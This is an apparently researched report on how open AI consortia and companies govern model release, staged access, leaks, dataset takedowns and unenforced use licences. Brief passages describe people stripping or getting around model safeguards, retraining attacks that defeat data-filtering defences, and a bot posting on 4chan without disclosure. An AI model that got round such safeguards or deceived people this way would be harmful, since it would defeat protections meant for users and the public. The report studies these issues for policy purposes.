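The licence also limits BigScience itself. Every contributor grants an "irrevocable" copyright permission to users who keep to its terms. In principle, a participant who later regretted the release could not withdraw their share of the work. BigScience kept the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict the use of a file on somebody else's computer.

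### Objections to the licence

In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected to the rule on disclosing machine-generated text. The researcher worked on hiding messages from censors in ordinary-looking text, and a label would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member promised to discuss the problem with colleagues.

Other critics thought a licence with such a list should not count as open. One participant in *Report from BLOOM working group*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, called BLOOM's licence "proprietary". The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, under which a licence can't exclude particular fields of use, however harmful.

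In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it". BigScience's lack of a legal identity made the question harder to answer. The project had considered becoming a legal entity, but this would have taken too long. Staying informal also let company employees volunteer without much oversight from their employers. As a result, the licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, and outsiders can't easily tell which of them could take a violator to court.

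The drafters later adapted the licence for any AI model. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to whoever licenses the model, and argues that the mere possibility of enforcement deters people. It also suggests that anyone with a harmless but forbidden use ask the licensor for an exception. For BLOOM, it is unclear which of the 1,000 participants could grant one.

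Mitchell's doubt and the censorship researcher's complaint are compatible, because a conscientious researcher may abandon a useful project over a clause that a harasser never reads. The restrictions probably have the most influence on established companies and universities, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, and the least on the people the drafters wanted to stop.

Licences of this kind spread quickly anyway. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues estimate that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. Stable Diffusion was one of the first, and the RAIL Initiative describes its licence as an adaptation of BLOOM's. So the terms that BigScience designed to restrain users may have helped Runway in its dispute with Stability AI.

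### BigCode's two companies

BigCode applied the same approach to models that write code. Harm de Vries, of the business software company ServiceNow, suggested it to Wolf, and their companies signed a research collaboration agreement. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), this agreement set the terms for bringing in other researchers. As with BigScience, release was planned before the wider community joined. The early milestones included training and releasing a 12-billion-parameter model that could match OpenAI's Codex.

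By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries. They had real influence over technical work, but the two companies kept control of most of what a release depends on:

| Matter | Who decided or controlled it |
|---|---|
| Technical choices | Working groups and task forces, which any participant could join |
| Disputes within a group | The group's leader, then the steering committee "as a last resort" |
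| New working groups | Participants proposed them and the steering committee approved them |
| Research strategy and publication goals | The steering committee, led jointly by the two companies |
| Computers for training | ServiceNow for the small SantaCoder model, Hugging Face for the larger StarCoder |
| Storage and distribution of the weights | Hugging Face |

The original core team also came entirely from the two companies, which contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees. Volunteers put in at least as much time, Hughes and colleagues estimate, but had no formal share in the final decision.

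The governance card explains how to settle a dispute among participants, but not one between ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Their private agreement may cover this. If it doesn't, Hugging Face would have had more power over StarCoder's release, because it had trained the model on its own computers and ran the site that distributed it. ServiceNow could still have published a copy if it had one.

BigCode's card has no rule for withholding a model. It discusses the danger that code models could help people write malware, and BigCode's licence bans that use, but the card sets no level of danger at which the steering committee would have to withhold a model. It gives participants who oppose a release only the chance to argue their case. BigCode's *Organization* page describes the same arrangement for settling disputes and refers readers to the card for details.

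The rules for data are more specific. Programmers could ask BigCode to remove their code from future versions of its training dataset, and an automatic check confirmed that the request came from the owner. 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's data. BigCode also planned to stop distributing the dataset in its existing form if it could no longer maintain it. A programmer outside the project therefore had a clearer right to withdraw their work than a participant who thought StarCoder was too dangerous to publish.

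BigCode's membership form specified the type of licence, according to the project's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1 - FAQ*, so participants knew roughly what they were joining. Anyone who objected to open release in principle could decline to join. This is a fair way to handle a disagreement that exists at the start, but it doesn't help a member who discovers a serious danger during the final tests.

StarCoder's licence goes further than BLOOM's in one respect by requiring anyone who shares a modified version to provide documentation at least as good as the original's, so that users know what has changed. But this requirement applies only after the weights are public.

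### EleutherAI's case for releasing models

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They had no supercomputer, so they used specialised chips lent by Google for their early models and processors supplied by the cloud company CoreWeave for a larger one. Google expected researchers in its programme to share their results, and its support gave it no right to block a release. The group became a non-profit organisation in 2023.

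EleutherAI's members have defended release mainly as a way to improve research. In 2021 Connor Leahy, a co-founder, argued on the group's blog that publishing a large language model would benefit AI safety because researchers outside the big companies needed such models to study. Leahy also thought that well-funded groups could build their own anyway. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman, the group's executive director, asked the US Senate for more public funding of open research and warned of the dangers of "secrecy and privatization". Another member told Linåker and colleagues that the group did not want knowledge to "stay locked up".

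The argument about safety research is strongest for models that resemble what companies already have, because releasing them adds little risk. It is weaker for the first model with a dangerous new ability. Someone has to decide which kind of model the group has built, because a general commitment to openness does not settle that.

Volunteers run many of EleutherAI's projects, and staff sometimes ask people who suggest an idea to take charge of it. But a core team makes the final decisions on the group's two main software tools, one for training models and one for testing them, because thousands of people depend on them. "We value community input," one EleutherAI member said, but "we are the decision makers". The member was talking about software, so this is only indirect evidence of who would approve a new model. It suggests that even a group with a strong volunteer tradition centralises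 decisions when mistakes would affect many people.

### Publicly funded models since 2025

Several newer projects are closer to the formal consortia of physics and genomics. The German project OpenGPT-X set the pattern, with ten research centres, universities and companies led by the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. A grant agreement gave each partner a specific job, such as evaluation for TU Dresden. According to Linåker and colleagues, projects like this usually assign authority through a partnership agreement. Unlike BigScience's charter, such an agreement at least identifies the parties and can give them enforceable duties.

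Public money also creates a presumption in favour of release. OpenGPT-X used 800,000 hours of processor time to train its model Teuken-7B, and an interviewee from Fraunhofer thought it right to "give something back to the public" because taxpayers had paid. The National Library of Norway, which trains Norwegian language models, tries to release whatever it legally can. Like the Bermuda rule, this principle is easy to defend to a funder, but it requires anyone who wants to withhold something to justify doing so.

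OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025, extends this kind of arrangement across Europe. About twenty universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague, are working on open models for the languages of the European Union. The EU funds much of the work, and public supercomputers provide the computing. The project has publicly committed to openness, but whether a single partner could delay or block a release depends on the contracts between the partners. With this many partners, it also matters who gets a full copy of the weights before release.

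Switzerland's Apertus involved far fewer institutions. The Swiss AI Initiative released the model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The two federal technology institutes, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, which ETH Zurich runs. The same small group of public bodies employed most of the developers, owned the computer and published the weights. Delaying a release should be easier in such a group than in a project with twenty partners, since fewer people have to agree and fewer are likely to hold copies. But outsiders can't tell from this arrangement who approved the release or whether a dissenting researcher could have stopped it.

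Apertus came out under Apache 2.0, which, unlike BLOOM's licence, has no list of forbidden uses. A project that publishes under such a licence has even less control after release and can't rely on later restrictions to deal with risks it noticed beforehand, so its internal decision becomes more important.

Marin, another recent project, makes its whole research and development process public from the first day, which Linåker and colleagues describe as a more radical form of openness than BigScience's or EleutherAI's. Outsiders can spot mistakes early and see who made each choice. But if a project run this way also posts intermediate weights during training, its members have no single release to approve or reject at the end. Before training began, or at least before the model became capable enough to worry them, they would have to agree on what would make them stop.

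## Have open AI projects staged a release or held something back?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

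Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved seemed to lack the skill to do much, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They could see far less of what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

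OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to delay releasing the full model, because it was one company and controlled the model. But it had described its method publicly, so others could build their own versions.

### Two copies of GPT-2

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, published a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their copy performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of their tests. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too. They also thought that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

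Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had trained his own copy two months earlier, also with computing from Google. He announced that he would release it on 1 July, published a long defence of his decision and asked readers to change his mind. According to his account, quoted in the discussion thread *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, OpenAI's staff talked to him for an hour without convincing him, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him.

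Leahy still believed most of his arguments about GPT-2. But he now thought that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He had consulted others before acting and then deferred to a shared norm, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to people in his position. A vote might have gone the other way, because he thought perhaps a majority of the people who wrote to him wanted him to release the model.

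Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it was poor. His *Addendum* compares the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. His scored 43.8 on one test, against 18.7 for OpenAI's, and 109.5 on another, against 8.6. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public. One commenter on the thread called the decision purely symbolic, and another pointed out that Leahy had agreed with this elsewhere. But Leahy also argues in the addendum that the faults were probably easy to fix and that his file might save someone else some computing.

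When OpenAI released the full model in November, it cited the lack of serious misuse, the useful applications people had found for the smaller versions, and what it had learned from outside researchers. It also accepted that withholding the largest version could no longer stop motivated people from building their own. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication between laboratories, since OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how other people's copies were progressing. The Brown team similarly complained that it had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions and had never got through.

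It is hard to say whether the nine months prevented any harm. The lack of misuse might mean that staging worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. By 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*), and much more capable models were freely available. OpenAI did get time to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones, and it could have stopped if the studies had found serious problems. An open consortium would get the same benefit only if its members kept the larger versions private in the meantime.

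### Letting some people in first

During the nine months, OpenAI gave four American research institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect it. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists might use it.

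OpenAI's contract allowed partners to use the model only for approved research and barred them from passing it on. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very limited.

These terms resemble a genetic repository's access agreement much more than BigScience's charter, but they took a lot of negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models, as some genomics projects do for data. Staging can fail quickly. Solaiman notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI opened hosted access.

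In 2019, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington jointly released their model GROVER in stages. GROVER could both write fake news and help detect it. The two institutions gave other researchers early access and discussed the dangers with people at OpenAI. This is a small example, but it shows that a staged release doesn't require a single owner.

The OpenFold Consortium, in which drug companies and academic laboratories develop open models that predict protein shapes, staged its release of OpenFold3 according to how finished the model was rather than how dangerous. In October 2025 it released a preview under the Apache 2.0 licence while work on the full version continued. Members who help to build and test a model see it before the public does. This early access can reward them for their money and work, but it would be a safety measure only if they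 had to keep the early version private and someone could cancel the public release after a bad test result.

BigCode used gated access for a dataset. Its training data, The Stack, came from public code, where programmers often leave passwords, keys and email addresses by mistake. To train a program to find these, BigCode selected 12,000 samples from The Stack and paid 1,399 online workers in 35 countries to mark the private information. Hughes and colleagues report that this cost $39,000. The detector scored 90% on a measure that combines how many secrets it finds with how often it is right. BigCode used it to mask private details in StarCoder's training data.

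BigCode published StarCoder but withheld the code samples in which people's passwords were marked. Researchers who want the samples have to apply, get approval for a specific project and accept terms of use. Withholding them had very little downside for BigCode, because most users of a code-writing model don't need them.

Withholding the samples gave only limited protection, because they came from The Stack, which anyone could download after accepting its terms. People had done so about 50,000 times by May 2023. BigCode was mainly withholding an index that would have made the secrets easy to find. This still helped, since a thief without the index would have to search terabytes of code. BigCode also held back the 102 terabytes of raw code from which it had built The Stack, keeping them so that its own staff could check licences and trace where files came from.

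### LAION takes its dataset down

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image-generating models. It contained more than 5.8 billion entries, each pairing a caption with a link to an image on the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that hundreds of the links led to known images of child sexual abuse. LAION had filtered the data for such material before release but missed these links.

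LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. It later complained that it had learned of the findings only that day, from Bloomberg, although the Stanford team had known for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw usually warn the organisation responsible before they tell the press, to give it time to act. More warning would have helped LAION clean up its own copies, but LAION still couldn't have recalled the copies that other people held.

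Cleaning the dataset took eight months, partly because LAION's staff could not legally look at the images. They used *hashes*, short codes computed from a file or web address that identify it without revealing its contents. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of its entries and found 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 links that Thiel had confirmed as live. Many of the other links were probably dead by then.

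In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, to applicants who gave their affiliation and agreed to use it for research. LAION also removed links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported over privacy concerns.

LAION had asked everyone with an old copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. The new version made the second option easier, because users could compare the two and delete whatever was missing from the new one. The comparison didn't reveal which entries were the 2,236 matches that LAION wanted to suppress, because LAION had also removed at least 65 million others that its filters flagged as suspicious. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries was a match.

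This gave people who wanted to comply a way to do so, but LAION could not force anyone to comply or count the remaining copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers often keep using withdrawn datasets, including in peer-reviewed papers. Some of the same material may also survive in other collections. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), LAION-5B overlapped heavily with CommonPool, another public dataset, because both drew on the same web crawl.

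The models trained on LAION-5B were even harder to fix. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that removing images from the dataset could not undo their effect on models already trained on them. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted companies to withdraw the "tainted models" too. An older version of Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular models for making explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024. Runway took it down days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models, and identical copies remained available elsewhere.

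Human Rights Watch could check LAION's dataset only because it was public, and even then it reviewed less than 0.0001% of the entries, or fewer than 6,000 images. A company's private dataset might contain the same links without any outsider knowing. Ideally, LAION would have used the child-protection groups' hashes before the first release, as it now recommends other organisations do.

### Leaving dangerous material out

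A consortium can avoid having to recall a dangerous capability by never training it into the model. This works particularly well for a large group, because every member can have a full copy of the weights and none can leak knowledge that the model never learned. It also means the consortium has to decide before training what to leave out.

Evo 2, released in February 2025, is a DNA model built by the Arc Institute with the chip company NVIDIA and several American universities. It learned to predict genetic sequences by training on about 9 trillion DNA letters. Its builders left viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing a dangerous human virus. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. As intended, the model was bad at predicting and generating human virus sequences. The builders then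 published the weights, code and training data.

Leaving out data on human viruses also hinders legitimate researchers, because a model that is bad at human viruses is of little help to someone developing a vaccine against one. Unlike gated access, this approach can't make an exception for a trusted virologist.

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same idea on language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter had two stages:

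1. A program looked for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight through.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The second stage matters because many harmless biology papers mention pathogens. In the last phase of training, which used more scientific text, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents, while the two stages together removed 5%. The team also trained a model on data filtered with the word list alone in every phase, which was cruder but less likely to miss documents that should be removed.

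Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly on a test of weapons-related biology, where guessing would score a quarter. The filtered models did much worse on that test but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. Further training can gradually restore the missing knowledge, though O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting good enough data would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

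Filtering also doesn't stop a model from reading a paper on a dangerous subject that someone gives it and answering questions about it. Extra training to make the models mishandle such material helped, but no defence the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it directly, so the model may not add much. They also doubt that filtering works on bad behaviour such as abusive language, since a model can learn that without specialised facts.

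These results come from small models that were weaker than others of their size, and from multiple-choice questions on topics related to weapons, not on weapons themselves. A much larger model might infer some of what was left out of its training data. Still, leaving material out of the training data is the most practical form of withholding for an open consortium, because it does not depend on every member keeping a promise.

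The team published its code and models, including the unfiltered model, which it considered less capable than models already available. But it held back the collection of documents its filter had removed. As with BigCode's list of secrets, this only made dangerous material less convenient to find. The documents came from public web data, so someone could probably reconstruct much of the collection with the published code.

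### Two companies keep a method secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

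Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) less than five months earlier. It describes an attack on a new digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, although the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

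The delay also gives organisations time to switch to newer cryptographic standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The findings will become less dangerous as organisations switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. They warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so they evidently don't expect the findings to stay secret indefinitely.

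Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939 also involved two groups working on the same discovery, but Joliot wanted to publish and no authority oversaw both groups. In 2026 both companies went to the same government, and each could give orders to the researchers who knew the details. It is unclear whether the companies formally promised each other to stay silent, or what would happen if one later decided to publish.

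An open consortium would have much more difficulty copying this approach, even if all its members could keep a secret. The two companies are withholding the findings and controlling access to the models that produced them. They are adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a consortium had already published the weights of a model that could find such weaknesses, anyone with enough computing power could try to repeat the discovery.

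### Has an open consortium refused to release a finished model?

BigScience, BigCode, EleutherAI and LAION do not appear to have refused to go ahead with a release. This conclusion is based on a few well-known projects and mainly on their own accounts of what they released, not on a dedicated search for refusals. A group that quietly abandoned a release might never have written about it.

The closest cases involve individuals and companies that did not have to persuade partners with their own copies of the model. Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues report that Hugging Face had decided by 2019 not to release some of its internal language models. Google trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found a wide range of inappropriate content in the data, according to Fortune (2023).

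Leahy helped to found EleutherAI only a year after withholding his model, but he had not necessarily changed his mind. EleutherAI argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed others that building such a model was simple. GPT-3 had also been in use for some time without a catastrophe, so another model of that size seemed unlikely to cause one.

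EleutherAI said it would refuse to release an "unprecedentedly large" model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. The figure was only an example, but it shows why it is hard to set a limit by size. Developers have since built models that are far smaller than this but far more capable than GPT-3.

Open groups may never have had a strong reason to withhold a model, because they have mostly built models similar to those companies already offered. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a model with a new and dangerous ability. It does suggest that they accept limits more easily when they can still release the useful part of the project. BigCode, LAION and the *Deep Ignorance* team all kept something back and published the rest. Filtering training data allows the same kind of compromise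 with a model, but only for dangers that the consortium recognises before training.

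## What happens when a partner or recipient releases an AI model anyway?

In October 2022 Stability AI was still working out how to release the next version of Stable Diffusion safely when its partner Runway published it. Stability complained of a leak, then dropped the complaint. Whether Runway broke an agreement depends on who owned the model, which the partners had never publicly settled.

### Who owned Stable Diffusion?

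The design came mainly from a university group in Munich, which included Robin Rombach, and from Patrick Esser of Runway. They and their colleagues described it in a paper in December 2021, and the group posted its code and an early trained model the next day. Björn Ommer, who led the group, later complained that Stability "jumped on this wagon only later on", according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). In 2022, however, he had credited the extra computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind, in LMU's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI*.

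Stability provided that computing power. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, agreed to give Rombach and another Munich researcher access to processors that Stability used at Amazon. In a session with users that Drennan transcribed in *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque said the training took 150,000 processor-hours at about $4 each, or $600,000.

On 10 August 2022 the partners offered the weights of their first release to researchers who applied, and on 22 August they offered them to everyone. Mostaque said that the weights leaked during the research stage. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* promised improved versions "in the coming period", so users expected a version 1.5.

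The best evidence on who controlled these early versions comes from the photo agency Getty Images' London lawsuit against Stability, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. The judge, Smith (2025), had to decide who had published versions 1.1 to 1.4. In messages from that summer, Mostaque called Stable Diffusion "our" model and planned to post it on both the university group's pages and Stability's. It appeared only on the group's pages, and Smith found that the group controlled them. The licence listed the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", not Stability.

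Stability told the court that it had received only "goodwill" for the computing. This argument served its interests in 2025, when it wanted to avoid liability for the early versions, as claiming version 1.5 as its property had in 2022. Getty had dropped version 1.5 from its case by then. Smith called that version "unofficial" in passing but did not decide who had the right to release it.

In the same messages, two days before the research release, an engineer at Hugging Face warned that people would remove the safeguards from the downloadable model, generate horrible things and blame "Stable Diffusion", which was also becoming Stability's brand. He suggested releasing the academic model under a different name. The partners didn't, and in October some users accused Runway of taking advantage of a name that Stability had made famous.

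### Version 1.5

Mostaque gave several reasons for delaying version 1.5, although he thought it was only a small improvement on 1.4. The developers had asked for more time because of "edge cases of danger". Stability was also taking over the model's online home from the university group and wanted legal advice first. Politicians were paying attention too. Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had urged the White House to act against unsafe releases and named Stability's as one. On the day Runway published, Stability's chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to stop illegal and harmful uses.

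Some users suspected that Stability's real motive was money, since it had just announced $101 million in funding. Caution and commercial interest would both have led it to act the same way, so it's impossible to tell from its public statements which mattered more.

A user also asked Mostaque what would stop Stability from closing its models once it had benefited from the community's work. He replied that all but one of its researchers and developers had contracts allowing them to release any model they worked on. "So legally, we can't stop them," he said. The contracts covered Stability's own staff, not Runway's. But the company had deliberately given nearly every developer the power to release a model alone, which is the situation where the unilateralist's curse applies.

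Runway posted version 1.5 on 20 October. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly, but left the files up while it waited for a formal legal request. Only Runway gave an explanation in the thread. One commenter there argued that hosts usually take disputed files down first, because wrongly delaying a release does less harm than wrongly allowing it. Another joked about downloading the model while reading the argument, so even a quick takedown would probably have come too late.

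Version 1.5 continued the training of version 1.2, whose licence let anyone modify the model and distribute the result. The licence didn't oblige people to share their modified versions, and it didn't grant rights to work that someone else had added and not released, so some commenters went too far in concluding that no version of Stable Diffusion could ever be stolen. If Runway's people did the extra training, Runway had a strong case. If Stability's people did some of it, Runway may also have needed their permission. No public document settles this or shows that Runway had promised to wait.

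By the time Stability launched version 2.0 on 24 November, it had hired Rombach. It trained the model from scratch, published it on its own pages and appeared on the licence as a copyright owner. These changes gave it the control over release that it had lacked in October. It also filtered explicit images out of the training data, though it loosened the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. None of this affected version 1.5, which people could keep using.

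Some people used version 1.5 for the kind of abuse Stability had said it feared. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes that version as "particularly implicated" in producing images of child sexual abuse. It is hard to blame this entirely on Runway's decision, because version 1.4 was already public and had been trained on similar data. A longer delay would have helped most if it had started before August.

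In 2024, Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion v1.5 page, where users accepted the model's licence. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked Hugging Face for help with accepting the licence now that the page was gone. A reply linked to another page with the same files.

### LLaMA's approved users

Meta's language model LLaMA is a better test of whether a clear agreement is enough. Meta trained it alone and announced it on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants accepted a licence that limited them to non-commercial research and did not allow them to share the weights.

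About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's official LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

Meta sent takedown notices for LLaMA to the sites it could reach. Hugging Face removed copies of the weights after Meta claimed copyright in them, according to a complaint on the Munich group's model page. In March GitHub took down a project by the developer Shawn Presser that contained only a script for downloading the weights. The notices made LLaMA harder to find on mainstream sites, but the torrent kept working. Meta does not appear to have publicly named or sued whoever leaked the model.

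So many people wanted access that a leak was likely. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for this first version, though it didn't approve them all.

Some researchers kept to Meta's terms even after the leak made them easy to ignore. The university team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built from LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users were supposed to get the original weights from Meta and combine the two. The differences worked equally well with a leaked copy, so the team couldn't make users follow the terms.

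In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the weak protections around the release. The next month Meta released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use, to almost anyone who accepted its terms. Meta had already published other large models and had commercial reasons to want developers to build on its work, so the leak didn't necessarily force it to give up on restricting access. But Meta could see from the leak how quickly developers would start building.

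A model from the French company Mistral leaked despite fewer recipients and better tracing. In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch didn't publicly demand its removal, and suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. The company could be relaxed about the leak because the model was already out of date.

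### Licences nobody has tested in court

Behavioural-use licences like Stable Diffusion's are common, and Llama's licences have also banned a list of uses since Llama 2. These terms have rarely led to any penalty. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley found many violations of AI companies' terms but no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction. The only sanctions they found were account suspensions, which don't affect anyone running a downloaded copy.

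They think developers have good reason not to sue. A copyright licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a novel. American copyright protects human creative work, but a training program, not a person, sets a model's weights. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people may not need permission to copy them, so the developer may have no permission to withdraw when they break the licence's conditions. The developer could still sue for breach of contract. But a contract normally binds only people who agreed to it, and American courts sometimes reject contract claims that would recreate copyright where the law doesn't grant it.

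This problem is worse for a consortium that publishes weights than for one that gives them to a few partners. A partner who signed an agreement and then leaked the model is bound by the contract and may also have disclosed a trade secret, while a stranger who downloads the leaked file hasn't agreed to anything.

Another weakness of Stable Diffusion's licence is doubt about who could grant it. The complaint that mentioned LLaMA came from someone whose copyrighted work was in the training data. In spring 2023 they argued that the Munich group could not license the model because nobody had established who held the rights to it. They asked for the licence to be withdrawn and set an April deadline for a reply, but neither the group nor Hugging Face answered officially in the thread.

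Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly rather than have courts make these licences enforceable, since private terms can also obstruct safety research and competition. Legislation would apply even to people who never saw the licence, but it would not help a consortium enforce a rule stricter than the law.

A licensor can do little about a violation, as one well-documented case shows. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta replied that any use by the army was unauthorised and broke its policy. But Meta could not switch the model off, and suing a foreign military would have been futile.

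Careless users may be more common than hostile ones. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 1.6 million models to 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links they found from a model to an application, the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence, many of them probably without having read the original.

The terms do influence established companies, which could be sued for breaking them. In June 2024 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, temporarily banned everything based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it found Stability's new licence unclear. Nobody sued, and Stability rewrote the licence a few weeks later.

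Developers have a stronger legal position when they run the model themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen credentials to get around the safeguards on its hosted image generator. Microsoft relied partly on computer-crime law, and a court let it seize a website the group used. Someone who generates the same images with downloaded weights hasn't broken into the developer's systems.

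### The hosting site decides

Because developers rarely sue, the site that hosts a model often decides what happens to it. Hugging Face made one of its first difficult decisions in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, had trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. He named the model GPT-4chan, let it post thousands of messages on the board without telling users that it was a bot, and uploaded its weights to Hugging Face.

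GPT-J's open-source licence didn't forbid any uses, so EleutherAI had no licence terms to enforce. Hugging Face first disabled the tool for trying Kilcher's model on its website. It considered restricting downloads to approved users, then blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere. More than 300 researchers and others later signed a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the bot. Some critics thought the model might still be useful for studying hate speech, a use that a complete block also prevents.

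Hugging Face has since written more detailed rules. The rules ban, for instance, sexual material made without the consent of the people it shows, and staff can ask for changes, restrict access or disable a page. They deal mainly with illegal or abusive content, so they would be less helpful to a consortium whose former partner had uploaded a generally useful model that could also help with cyberattacks.

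Hugging Face hasn't always applied its rules consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up very similar models of Joe Biden. In one case a co-founder justified the removal partly by citing the terms of the underlying software, which did not allow models made for "political purposes". Such restrictions on use are rarely enforced, and here the host enforced one selectively, rather than the software's developers enforcing it themselves.

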